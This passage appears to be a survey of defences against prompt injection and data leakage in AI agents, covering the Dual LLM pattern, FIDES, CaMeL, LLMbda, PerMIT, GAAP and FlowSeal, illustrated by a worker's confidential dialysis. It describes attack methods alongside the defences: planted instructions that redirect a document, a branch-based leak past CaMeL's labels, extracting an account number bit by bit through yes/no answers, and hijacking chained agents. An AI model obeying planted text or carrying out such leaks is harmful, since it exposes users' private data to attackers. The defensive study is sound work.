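Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this division as a defence against prompt injection. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined* model reads emails, web pages and other risky text, but has no tools, so it can't act on an instruction hidden there. If it extracts Ruth's loyalty number from an email, the surrounding code might store it as $loyalty-number. The privileged model can then write "send $loyalty-number to the airline", and the code fills in the value without showing it to that model.

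Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a gap in this pattern when they introduced their own system, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so text planted there can make it return an attacker's address instead. The agent then carries out exactly the steps the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

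The pattern also doesn't restrict where the planner sends a variable. A planner that has never seen Ruth's email could still forward a summary of it to her manager. FIDES and CaMeL, the two best-known systems of this type, therefore attach labels to the stored values and check the labels before each tool call.

### How FIDES hides and checks data

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues use labels to decide both what to hide from the planner and which calls to allow.

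1. The user's request starts the conversation, normally with the label "trusted and public".
2. The planner requests a tool. The result comes back with a label, either for the whole result or for each field.
3. FIDES compares these labels with the label of the conversation so far. It puts any more restricted item into a variable and shows the planner only the name. It shows the rest in full. The conversation keeps its old label.
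4. The planner proposes the next tool call, using variable names where it needs hidden values.
5. FIDES fills in the values, which keep their own labels.
6. A policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments. If the call passes, FIDES runs it and gives the result the join of all the labels involved.

Because each argument has its own label, a policy can treat arguments differently. For example, it can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow text from the web in the body.

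In the Lyon booking, the loyalty number would go into a variable that only Ruth may read. The planner could still ask the travel desk to book the 9:40 flight on Tuesday, as long as it had looked only at data the travel desk may read. The policy engine would block the message if it included the loyalty number.

The planner can pass on a summary of hidden content without reading it, because the quarantined model can write the summary and FIDES can store it in another variable. But sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content, as when Ruth asks the assistant to reply to the hotel only if the hotel's email contains a question. The planner can then open the variable, which adds the email's label to the conversation, or ask the quarantined model for a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no.

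### Explicit secrecy

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce *explicit secrecy*, a weaker condition than noninterference. Take one particular sequence of steps that the agent might follow, and let *g* be its combined effect on stored data. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two states of that data that look the same to an observer who sees only the public parts. Explicit secrecy requires that

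if d₁ and d₂ look the same, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same.

The comparison keeps the agent's steps fixed, so it detects secrets that those steps copy into public data, but not what the observer learns from which steps the agent took. Suppose an assistant sends a hotel the fixed message "Please call the guest about meals" only when the guest's mailbox mentions dialysis. The message contains nothing from the mailbox, so it satisfies explicit secrecy. But a hotel clerk who knows the rule learns from the message that the guest's mailbox mentions dialysis.

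Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive. In their setting, it would essentially stop an agent from using any tool that might change something public once the agent had used any tool that might read secret data. After opening Ruth's calendar, the assistant couldn't even send the hotel her arrival time. Several established systems for web browsers and phones have made the same compromise.

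### How well FIDES works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, the attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic planner that reads everything. FIDES without policy checks still allowed 21, because the planner could open a variable and obey the text inside. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few, but the researchers reviewed them and found, for example, that the checks had blocked some of the calls.)

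The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered some of the lost tasks, but not in the travel setting. Many travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the basic planner lost few tasks there, while GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. OpenAI's o1 used the variables better and raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

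These results are weak evidence of how FIDES would handle Ruth's secrets, because in the tests it hid data only if the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The researchers also labelled a field untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, though some later work still uses GPT-4o. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which completed 33.2% of tasks. The same agent completed 62.5% with a different policy, based on where data came from, so the choice of policy can greatly affect task completion even when the model stays the same.

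Kolluri and colleagues improved on FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and rules. Their agent, Prudentia, must justify opening a variable and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

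Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users release private data in bulk in the same way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Ruth would still have to approve disclosures one at a time.

### CaMeL

A FIDES planner chooses each step after seeing the visible results of the last one. In CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program before anything reads the data. For a request to tell the travel desk when Ruth's hotel stops checking guests in, the program might be:

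```
email = latest_email(sender="hotel")
time = quarantined_model("Find the latest check-in time", email)
send_message(to="travel desk", body=time)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted form of Python. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter gives every value *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short policy function checks these records and allows or denies the call. Here *time* comes from an email that only Ruth may read, so the interpreter would stop the message or ask her to approve it. In the example with Bob's document, a policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source.

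Text in the email can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new steps. The planner also never receives the email's contents, so a company could use a powerful model from an outside provider as the planner and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines. Willison describes this as a privacy bonus. The provider wouldn't have access to Ruth's mailbox, but her employer still would.

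*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original tests, stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests with the policies switched on, described below, have been less favourable. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed no tasks. AgentDyn's tasks change as the agent works, which is hard for a system that plans everything in advance.

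CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and update the security policies, and that users who receive too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, since he finds them hard himself. The designers also left a formal proof of security to future work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor basis for such a proof, because features such as exceptions make it hard to predict where information can go. It recommends a simpler language with limited loops and explicit conditions.

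The quality of the planner matters too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate ordinary desktop software, where the planner writes much longer programs with more branches. In a small comparison of planners, GPT-5 did by far the best.

### A leak through a branch not taken

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a program can get a secret past CaMeL's labels. The method exploits the problem with branches described earlier, where a variable that the program leaves unchanged keeps its public label. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

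Their example leaks whether a bank balance exceeds some amount. The same trick would work for whether Ruth's diagnosis field is filled in. Let *a* and *b* be two public variables that both start as "yes". The program has three instructions:

1. If the diagnosis field is filled in, set *a* to "no".
2. If *a* is "yes", set *b* to "no".
3. If *b* is "yes", email the hotel.

| After instruction | Field filled in | Field empty |
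|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* = no, restricted | *a* = yes, public |
| 2 | *b* = yes, public | *b* = no, public |
| 3 | The hotel gets an email | The hotel gets nothing |

When the field is filled in, the first instruction changes *a* because of restricted data, so CaMeL correctly restricts *a*. The second instruction then does nothing, because *a* is no longer "yes". CaMeL raises the label of *b* only if the instruction changes *b*, so *b* stays public. The final check therefore allows the email, even though the value of *b* depends entirely on the diagnosis field.

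The planner has seen only Ruth's request, so it is unlikely to write this program by accident. The flaw still matters because a guarantee should cover any program the planner writes, even if the planner is a faulty or compromised model.

Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the code around CaMeL's interpreter. That code lets the planner try again when a run fails. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so a failure can reveal one bit. Most systems tolerate a single leaked bit, but with retries a program can reveal a secret one bit at a time.

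### LLMbda and its guarantee

Garby and colleagues propose an alternative called LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It includes operations for prompting a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and running code that the model writes. Every value and conversation has a label. A designer can build the two-model pattern from these operations, but the language doesn't require it.

LLMbda prevents the leak through the untaken branch by stopping any program that tries to change public data based on private data. It applies this rule to conversations as well as variables, so a program can't add a line to a public conversation only when the diagnosis field is filled in.

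This stopping complicates the guarantee, since a stopped run can itself reveal something. Garby and colleagues therefore prove a version of probabilistic noninterference that makes an allowance for runs that never produce a result. Let μ(*o*) and ν(*o*) be the probabilities of a visible outcome *o* under two different values of the protected input. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs don't finish. The condition amounts to

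Σ max(μ(o), ν(o)) ≤ 1, summed over all visible outcomes.

In the earlier flight example, the larger probabilities are 70% for a morning flight (with the field filled in) and 50% for a later one (with the field empty). They add up to 120%, so the assistant violates the condition. Now suppose that some runs fail:

| Outcome | Field filled in | Field empty | Larger probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning flight | 50% | 55% | 55% |
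| Later flight | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| No result | 20% | 5% | Not counted |

The total is 95%, so this assistant meets the condition even though its behaviour differs in the two cases. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between the two sets of outcomes can't exceed the average failure rate, which is 12.5% here. The actual difference is 7.5%, half the sum of the 5-point and 10-point gaps. If every run produces a result, the probabilities must match exactly.

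The Lean proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model generates while the agent is running, and doesn't assume that the model behaves well. It also covers the interpreter that calls the model, so the proof and the running software use the same code. The agent's developers must still label its data sources correctly and put the right checks on its tools.

LLMbda lets a program explicitly endorse untrusted data. The tests showed how endorsement can weaken protection against hostile instructions, but Garby and colleagues prove that it can't weaken the protection of secrets, because trustworthiness and secrecy are separate parts of each label.

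### LLMbda and CaMeL on newer models

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first develops its program on invented data, where it can correct errors without exposure to restricted information. It then runs the finished program on the real data. The researchers ran 16 tasks three times each without attacks, and also ran each task with each of nine attacks. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so its totals cover fewer runs.

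| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

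Across the three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs of Randori. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file and the attacker has replaced the bill. The agent endorsed the file and paid. When the researchers disabled endorsement, the attack failed, but so did some legitimate payments, because no label can distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file.

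Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Randori did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, partly because Randori's planner can endorse data in advance. Without endorsement, Randori completed 30 of 48 tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are large and small differences between these figures mean little. But Garby and colleagues cite a similar fall on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and eight with them on. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions.

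They also point out that the main security figures make the label checks look more important than they are. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would never include. Planning before reading generally defeats those attacks without the label checks. Only the other 47 combinations test whether the checks work.

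### Memory and later tasks

An assistant that keeps notes can bring restricted data back into its planning weeks later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, Tuesday's request looks harmless but sends the money to the wrong account. The paper's system stores results with their labels and shows later planners only a description of each result. It also checks the whole plan before running any of it. On AgentDojo, the system reduced successful attacks to zero, but the label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29%. Many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information, which the strict rules forbid.

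PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, puts a confirmation step between stored material and the planner. A quarantined model can search everything in memory, but the planner receives untrusted entries only as opaque references. Before releasing an entry to the planner, PerMIT displays its exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. The user, or a language model checking on the user's behalf, then accepts or rejects the entry.

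Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design, and have checked the proofs for a single user in Lean. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same user input and the same randomness but different hidden memories. If *D* is everything displayed for confirmation, including the decisions, and *B* is everything the planner does, then

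if D₁ = D₂, then B₁ = B₂.

Hidden memories can influence the planner only through what PerMIT displays. This limit applies to the planner's choice of actions as well as to copied text. PerMIT enforces it without inspecting the planner's reasoning, because the planner never receives the hidden text.

The guarantee depends on good decisions at the confirmation step. No attack succeeded against PerMIT in tests with Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant instructions in memory for a later session. But a confirmation covers one exact value and one tool, with no limit on time or purpose. Suppose Ruth lets the assistant use the phrase "low-potassium meals" in an email to a hotel, and later confirms her manager's address for a different email. PerMIT would then allow the assistant to send that phrase to her manager without asking again.

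### Limiting disclosure when the planner may be compromised

FIDES and CaMeL assume that the planner and the user's request can be trusted. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that makes neither assumption. GAAP focuses on which outside parties receive which private data, so it is closer to a release limit than most of these designs.

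Users give GAAP their private data under names such as "date of birth", and use those names in their requests. A permissions database records who may receive each item. GAAP uses descriptions of the tools to determine who would see each item. For instance, sending an email reveals its contents to the email provider as well as the recipient. If a tool call would reveal an item to someone new, GAAP pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses it, then saves the decision.

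GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures, because data can come back from an outside service in a different form. Suppose Ruth lets the airline know that she needs a special meal, and the next day she asks the assistant to forward the airline's confirmation to her manager. That disclosure is in the log, so GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the meal request and asks her before forwarding it.

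In Stanley and colleagues' tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data, including some that succeeded against other leading systems. It reduced the rate of completed tasks by at most 10%. GAAP isn't designed to stop attacks that make the agent do something unwanted without revealing private data, so a company might combine it with a system that is.

### When agents call other agents

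A company might have one agent that coordinates others, such as an email agent and a database agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. CaMeL kept this instruction away from the planner both when the database agent returned the data and when the coordinating agent summarised it. The coordinating agent then put the summary into a written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. As a result, the notification agent's planner read the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though each agent had followed its own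 rules.

The remedy is to send trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, keeping the labels on the data. In tests with five models, 0.0% of attacks succeeded with this separation, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL independently and 12.9% with no protection. The loophole was therefore rare in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. The agents completed fewer tasks with the separation, although the drop was modest for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so the results cover the hijacking of agents, not the disclosure of secrets.

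### Deployment

These designs have started to appear in developer tools. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers can turn on a version of the two-model pattern that hides untrusted results automatically and asks for approval when a call breaks a policy.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes further work with GitHub, whose server for connecting agents to code repositories can attach labels to its results. It labels material from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and material from private ones "private" and "trusted". GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can use these labels to stop an instruction in a public repository from making the agent publish private code. Copilot's support is experimental. Users must turn it on, and it covers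 only some of the server's tools. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to services that don't provide their own, but somebody has to write labelling rules for each tool.

One of Microsoft's examples involves no attacker. An assistant answering Alex's email reads a message from Priya with confidential sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. A reply based on both messages may go only to Alex, so the system stops the assistant from sending it to Marco. This is the kind of mistake Ruth has to worry about. However, Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages has the same gap as the rule used by Kolluri and colleagues, because it checks the recipients only if the agent has read something untrusted.

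Outside Microsoft, *APPA* (2026) tested a system that tracks labels and helps the agent recover when a policy blocks it. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in simulated business tasks and a set of security tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These results, like AgentDojo's, depend on the policies the researchers chose.

### What the isolated model can still conclude

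These designs control who can receive the quarantined model's output and whether that output can influence the planner, but none of them imposes a derivation limit. The quarantined model reads Ruth's mailbox in full and may well work out that she is on dialysis. No label or policy check examines what it concludes.

This is enough to enforce a release limit if the labels match what the company wants to protect. If the quarantined model infers from an email that Ruth needs dialysis, its note takes the email's label, so only Ruth may read the note. But the same conclusion drawn from her calendar could go to her manager.

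A use limit is harder to enforce because the quarantined model may end up making the decision. For the Singapore job, a planner without access to anyone's calendar can't choose two engineers, so it would have to get two names from the quarantined model and put them into the proposal. The planner would never receive the information that Ruth was ill, but the quarantined model might have left her out because of it.

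Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise an action. Ruth's calendar may influence who goes to Singapore without authorising the assistant to tell anyone why. But labels on whole files are too coarse to let her working hours influence the decision while preventing her health from doing so.

The company can apply data minimisation by giving the quarantined model only the hours when each engineer is unavailable, but two weeks of those hours may still reveal the pattern of Ruth's treatment.

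## Releasing results drawn from restricted data

An assistant that released nothing drawn from Ruth's calendar couldn't book her a flight, because the departure time depends on when she is free. Any workable limit therefore has exceptions, and a careless exception can undo the limit. Security researchers call a deliberate, authorised release of information derived from restricted data *declassification*. Ordinary software does this all the time. For example, a login page that rejects a stranger's guess reveals that the guess is not the password, which noninterference would forbid.

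### Four questions about a release

*Declassification*, a survey by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts release policies by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that addresses only one of these can fail badly. In their example, a shop may record up to four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. The policy limits what the shop may release but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can soon get the whole number by asking for a different four with each purchase.

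An exception for Ruth's hotel in Lyon could answer all four questions:

| Question | Exception | What could happen without this part |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The words "low-potassium meals", with no reason | The assistant adds that she has kidney failure |
| Who? | Only Ruth can approve the release | The hotel gets the information just by asking |
| Where? | Only through the meal field of the booking form | The words also turn up in an email to the travel desk |
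| When? | Only after Ruth has accepted the booking | Hotels that merely quoted a price learn about her diet |

Rules about what a system may release have a simple mathematical form. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, but nothing else about it. Then any two secrets *m* and *n* that are both odd or both even must produce the same visible output *s*:

if m mod 2 = n mod 2, then s(m) = s(n).

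The condition for the Singapore decision has the same form, with Ruth's unavailable hours in place of odd and even.

A condition of this form also permits everything that follows from the permitted fact. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a program that may release a *hash* of a password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. If no other password has the same hash, one standard definition also lets the program print the password itself, because the hash determines it, even though working it out might take years. Similarly, an assistant that may release Ruth's unavailable hours may add that they look like dialysis sessions, as it could under the label rules.

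Sabelfeld and Sands do not address why a system releases information. They consider the question important, but think it belongs to the design of a particular application rather than to its code. Research on purpose-bound inference addresses this question.

### Keeping outsiders from steering a release

*Robust declassification* addresses who controls a release. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, explain it with a one-line program:

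p = u × s.

Here *s* is a secret, *p* is a value the attacker can see, and *u* is a value the attacker can change, which starts at zero. An attacker who only watches sees zero, whatever the secret is, but one who changes *u* to 1 sees the secret. A program satisfies robust declassification if attackers who interfere can learn nothing that they couldn't have learned by only watching. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes this property as preventing attackers from influencing the decision to disclose something or the choice of what to disclose. Without this protection, an attacker might replace the information that someone meant to release with a different secret, as *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) points out.

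This would protect Ruth from a hotel that writes to the assistant asking about "any medical needs", since the hotel's question could not affect what the assistant reveals. It would not protect her from the assistant itself, because robust declassification accepts any release that an attacker can't influence, however damaging. Costa and colleagues note that a policy that checks only whether a tool call was decided in a trusted context is a form of robust declassification, because it assumes that releases decided there are intentional.

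The condition can also be too strict. According to *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025), enforcing it means prohibiting endorsement, the mechanism LLMbda uses to let a program act on an outside document. For example, an assistant that answers questions from hotels has to let those questions affect its answers.

A looser condition, *nonmalleable information flow*, allows outsiders some influence. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate it with a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. In a badly designed system, Bob can set his bid to "Alice's bid plus one" without reading hers, and so win at the lowest possible price. The condition prevents this but still lets Bob submit his own number. In general, outsiders may supply values they choose themselves, but gain nothing by supplying values computed from data they can't read. Kanniwadi and Myers also built a set of programming rules that enforces these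 conditions, and checked their proofs by computer. The rules apply to conventional programs, so they could govern the code around a language model but not the model's choice of words.

### Limiting the form of an answer

A simple way to limit what an answer reveals is to allow only a few possible answers. When the planner in FIDES asks the quarantined model about a hidden email, it can specify the form of the reply, and the software prevents the model from producing anything else. Costa and colleagues add this form to the data's label. They rank the forms by how much information each can carry, from a yes/no answer, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A company could then let the assistant use a yes/no answer drawn from Ruth's mailbox in a message to the travel desk, while blocking free text from the same source.

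If an answer has *N* possible values, it can carry at most log₂ *N* bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four meal types | 4 | 2 bits |
| A time of day, to the minute | 1,440 | 10.5 bits |
| A nine-digit number | 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 bits |
| An 80-character line of letters and spaces | 27⁸⁰ | 380 bits |

A limit on each answer does little if there is no limit on the number of answers. Suppose an email contains a nine-digit account number and an attacker can ask an AI assistant yes/no questions about it. The attacker asks whether the number is at least 500,000,000, then whether it is in the upper half of the remaining range, and so on. Each answer stays within a limit of one bit and halves the number of possibilities. Thirty answers can distinguish 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possibilities, which is enough to identify any nine-digit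 number. If the assistant can also decline to answer, and whether it declines depends on the number, each question has three possible outcomes and 19 questions are enough.

The system therefore needs to keep a running total of the bits it releases. With a budget of eight bits, the attacker could get eight yes/no answers or one choice from a list of 256. Either way, about 3.9 million account numbers would still be possible.

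*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a budget, which has not yet been implemented. For each category of restricted data, such as payroll, the system counts how many bytes an agent has read and how many it has sent since it began reading that category. The agent can't have leaked more than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that has read 64 bytes of payroll data and sent two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes. Every byte sent counts as a possible leak, since a secret could be hidden anywhere in a message. A 200-character email to a hotel would therefore use up about 200 bytes of the budget, even if it contained only an arrival time.

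To avoid this, Eisenach and colleagues separate the agent that reads private data from the one that uses the internet. In Ruth's case, the online agent could compile a list of eight hotels in Lyon without knowing anything about her. The private agent, which has read her mailbox, would reply with a number from one to eight. That reply carries at most three bits, no matter how much the private agent has read. The limit assumes that nothing in the list came from private data.

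Limiting the number of bits released works for long secrets such as account numbers, but not for a diagnosis that fits in a single bit. For example, a three-bit limit allows a choice among eight hotels. If seven are in the city centre and the eighth is next to a dialysis clinic, choosing the eighth suggests that the guest needs dialysis.

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose budget instead counts estimated risk. The application's developer supplies several versions of each message, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation. The system discards the versions that don't give the recipient enough to do its job, then picks the least revealing of the rest. It estimates how much that version adds to what the recipient could infer from earlier messages, and deducts that estimate from the budget. If no version fits, the system can send nothing, ask the user, or have a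 trusted service complete the private step.

Xu and colleagues tested five budgets in simulated group tasks, with 600 runs for each. They measured leakage by how much the agents' internal messages, tool calls and notes improved an attacker's guesses about a private fact, compared with seeing only the final result:

| Budget (in units of estimated risk) | Tasks completed | Gain in accuracy for the strongest attacker |
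|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 |

Above a budget of 1.0, the agents leaked more without completing more tasks. The budget can account for meaning, unlike a count of bits, but it offers no guarantee if the risk estimates are wrong. The agents also ran on small models that were old by 2026, so their completion rates are weak evidence about current models.

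### Releases created by trusted code

A yes/no answer often gives too little information. In the earlier CaMeL example, the travel desk needs to know when Ruth's hotel stops checking guests in, but the time comes from an email that only she may read. A *typed release* would let the desk see the time but not the rest of the email.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains how trusted code can create one. For the hotel's email, the process would be as follows.

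1. A model reads the email and proposes a value, such as "23:30". The system still treats this value as untrusted.
2. Trusted code converts the value to a standard format and checks it against fixed rules. "She is on dialysis" fails because it is not a time.
3. If the value passes, the code creates a release that records its type, its source, and the one field it may enter.
4. Before the message goes out, a separate gate checks that the release matches that field.

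Suitable values include times, file paths, approval numbers and choices from a short list. A general explanation in ordinary language isn't suitable. The system can pass it along as quoted text, but quoting it doesn't allow it to determine what the agent does.

Santos-Grueiro designed the system to protect integrity. For example, a software agent may take the path of a broken file from an error log that an attacker could have altered. The release allows that path to be used in the "file path" field, but not to determine which tool the agent uses or to mark a change as approved. In label terms, this is closer to endorsement than declassification, although the paper calls the code that creates the release a "declassifier". In 400 test episodes with software repositories, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and the tests found no case in which untrusted text gained authority it should not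 have had. The tests did not measure whether the system kept secrets.

The same process can limit the disclosure of secrets because the code controls what leaves the restricted source. The company could round check-in times to the half hour, leaving 48 possible values and reducing the capacity from 10.5 bits to 5.6. But the code can verify only what its rules cover. It can confirm that "23:30" is a valid time, but not whether the hotel really stops checking guests in then or whether the time conveys something else. Santos-Grueiro states that the system does not guarantee that such rules are complete.

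Some releases depend on a person's judgement. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) ties each human approval for sensitive data to the exact content, the sender, the recipient, and the versions of the documents the content came from. Each approval works only once, so if Ruth lets the assistant tell a hotel about low-potassium meals, it can't reuse her approval to tell her manager, as it could under PerMIT. The approval also leaves the original email's label unchanged, so the rest of the email stays restricted. However, the system can't stop the hotel from forwarding the message after receiving it.

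Within a system, software can enforce conditions on what happens to a message after its release. Xu and colleagues attach a recipient, an expiry time, and rules about forwarding, logging and storage to each message. They compared this with a system that released the same text without enforcing any conditions. When agents attempted prohibited uses, such as forwarding a message or retrieving it after it had expired, they succeeded 99.9% of the time without enforcement and 0.4% of the time with it. The first figure is unsurprising because nothing in that system blocked them, but the comparison shows that making a message less revealing doesn't control where it goes next.

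### Checking a message with a separate model

Fixed rules can handle a check-in time, but they can't determine whether an ordinary email reveals Ruth's illness. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that uses a language model to make that judgment but keeps the model out of the conversation that an attacker can influence.

1. People or software register sensitive records, along with their owners and who may receive them.
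2. Code intercepts every tool call that would write or share something, whether or not the agent thinks privacy is at stake.
3. The code allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks those to recipients on a blacklist. For anyone else, it works out which protected records the recipient isn't authorised to see.
4. If there are any, a separate model receives those records and the proposed message, but not the conversation. It answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might itself reveal something.
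5. If the message is blocked, the agent can rewrite it or ask the owner of the records for permission.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof covers the code that calls the checker. The model still has to judge whether a sentence reveals a secret, and the proof does not establish how often that judgement is wrong.

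The evidence for the checker's accuracy comes from tests. Shim and colleagues devised attacks that disguise the extraction of private information as routine work, so that an agent relying on privacy instructions doesn't apply them. Against one elaborate set of instructions, these attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items. Across all the attacks they tried, old and new, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. Of the five alternatives, the one that completed the most (75.9%) leaked 13.3% to 54.7% of items under the new attacks.

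The researchers also removed parts of FlowSeal to see what each contributed. These are the results for one of the new attacks:

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The 0% comes from a test in which every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for permission. Even so, the table shows that without the checker's judgement, the system either blocks useful work or allows serious leaks.

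The harmless tasks did not require any sensitive information, so they show only that FlowSeal lets unrelated messages through. In a separate test, the right outcome was to share the information, and the owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the items, while four alternatives shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. FlowSeal's agents asked for permission less often. An assistant like this might keep Ruth's secret from a hotel but fail to arrange the meals she wanted.

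Ruth faces another difficulty because FlowSeal instructs the checker to block anything derived from a protected record. If the company registered her calendar, a strict checker would block any flight chosen to fit it. Without that record, the checker would have nothing about her illness to compare with the message. Ruth could register the sentence "I am on dialysis" herself, but she would need to store it where her employer couldn't read it.

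Shim and colleagues report that paraphrases are the checker's main weakness. It can miss a sensitive fact that is reworded or included in a longer sentence, and it can block a harmless message that only mentions a protected record by name.

### How exceptions go wrong

Exceptions often permit more than their authors intended. Sabelfeld and Sands propose testing any definition of permitted release by whether it prevents a permitted release from hiding other leaks. For example, permission to publish encrypted data should not let a program publish the same data unencrypted. Approving a recipient can also permit too much. FlowSeal always allows messages to trusted recipients, so an approval must stay tied to the records it was given for. If Ruth's approval of one sentence about meals put the hotel on the trusted list, the assistant could send the hotel everything else.

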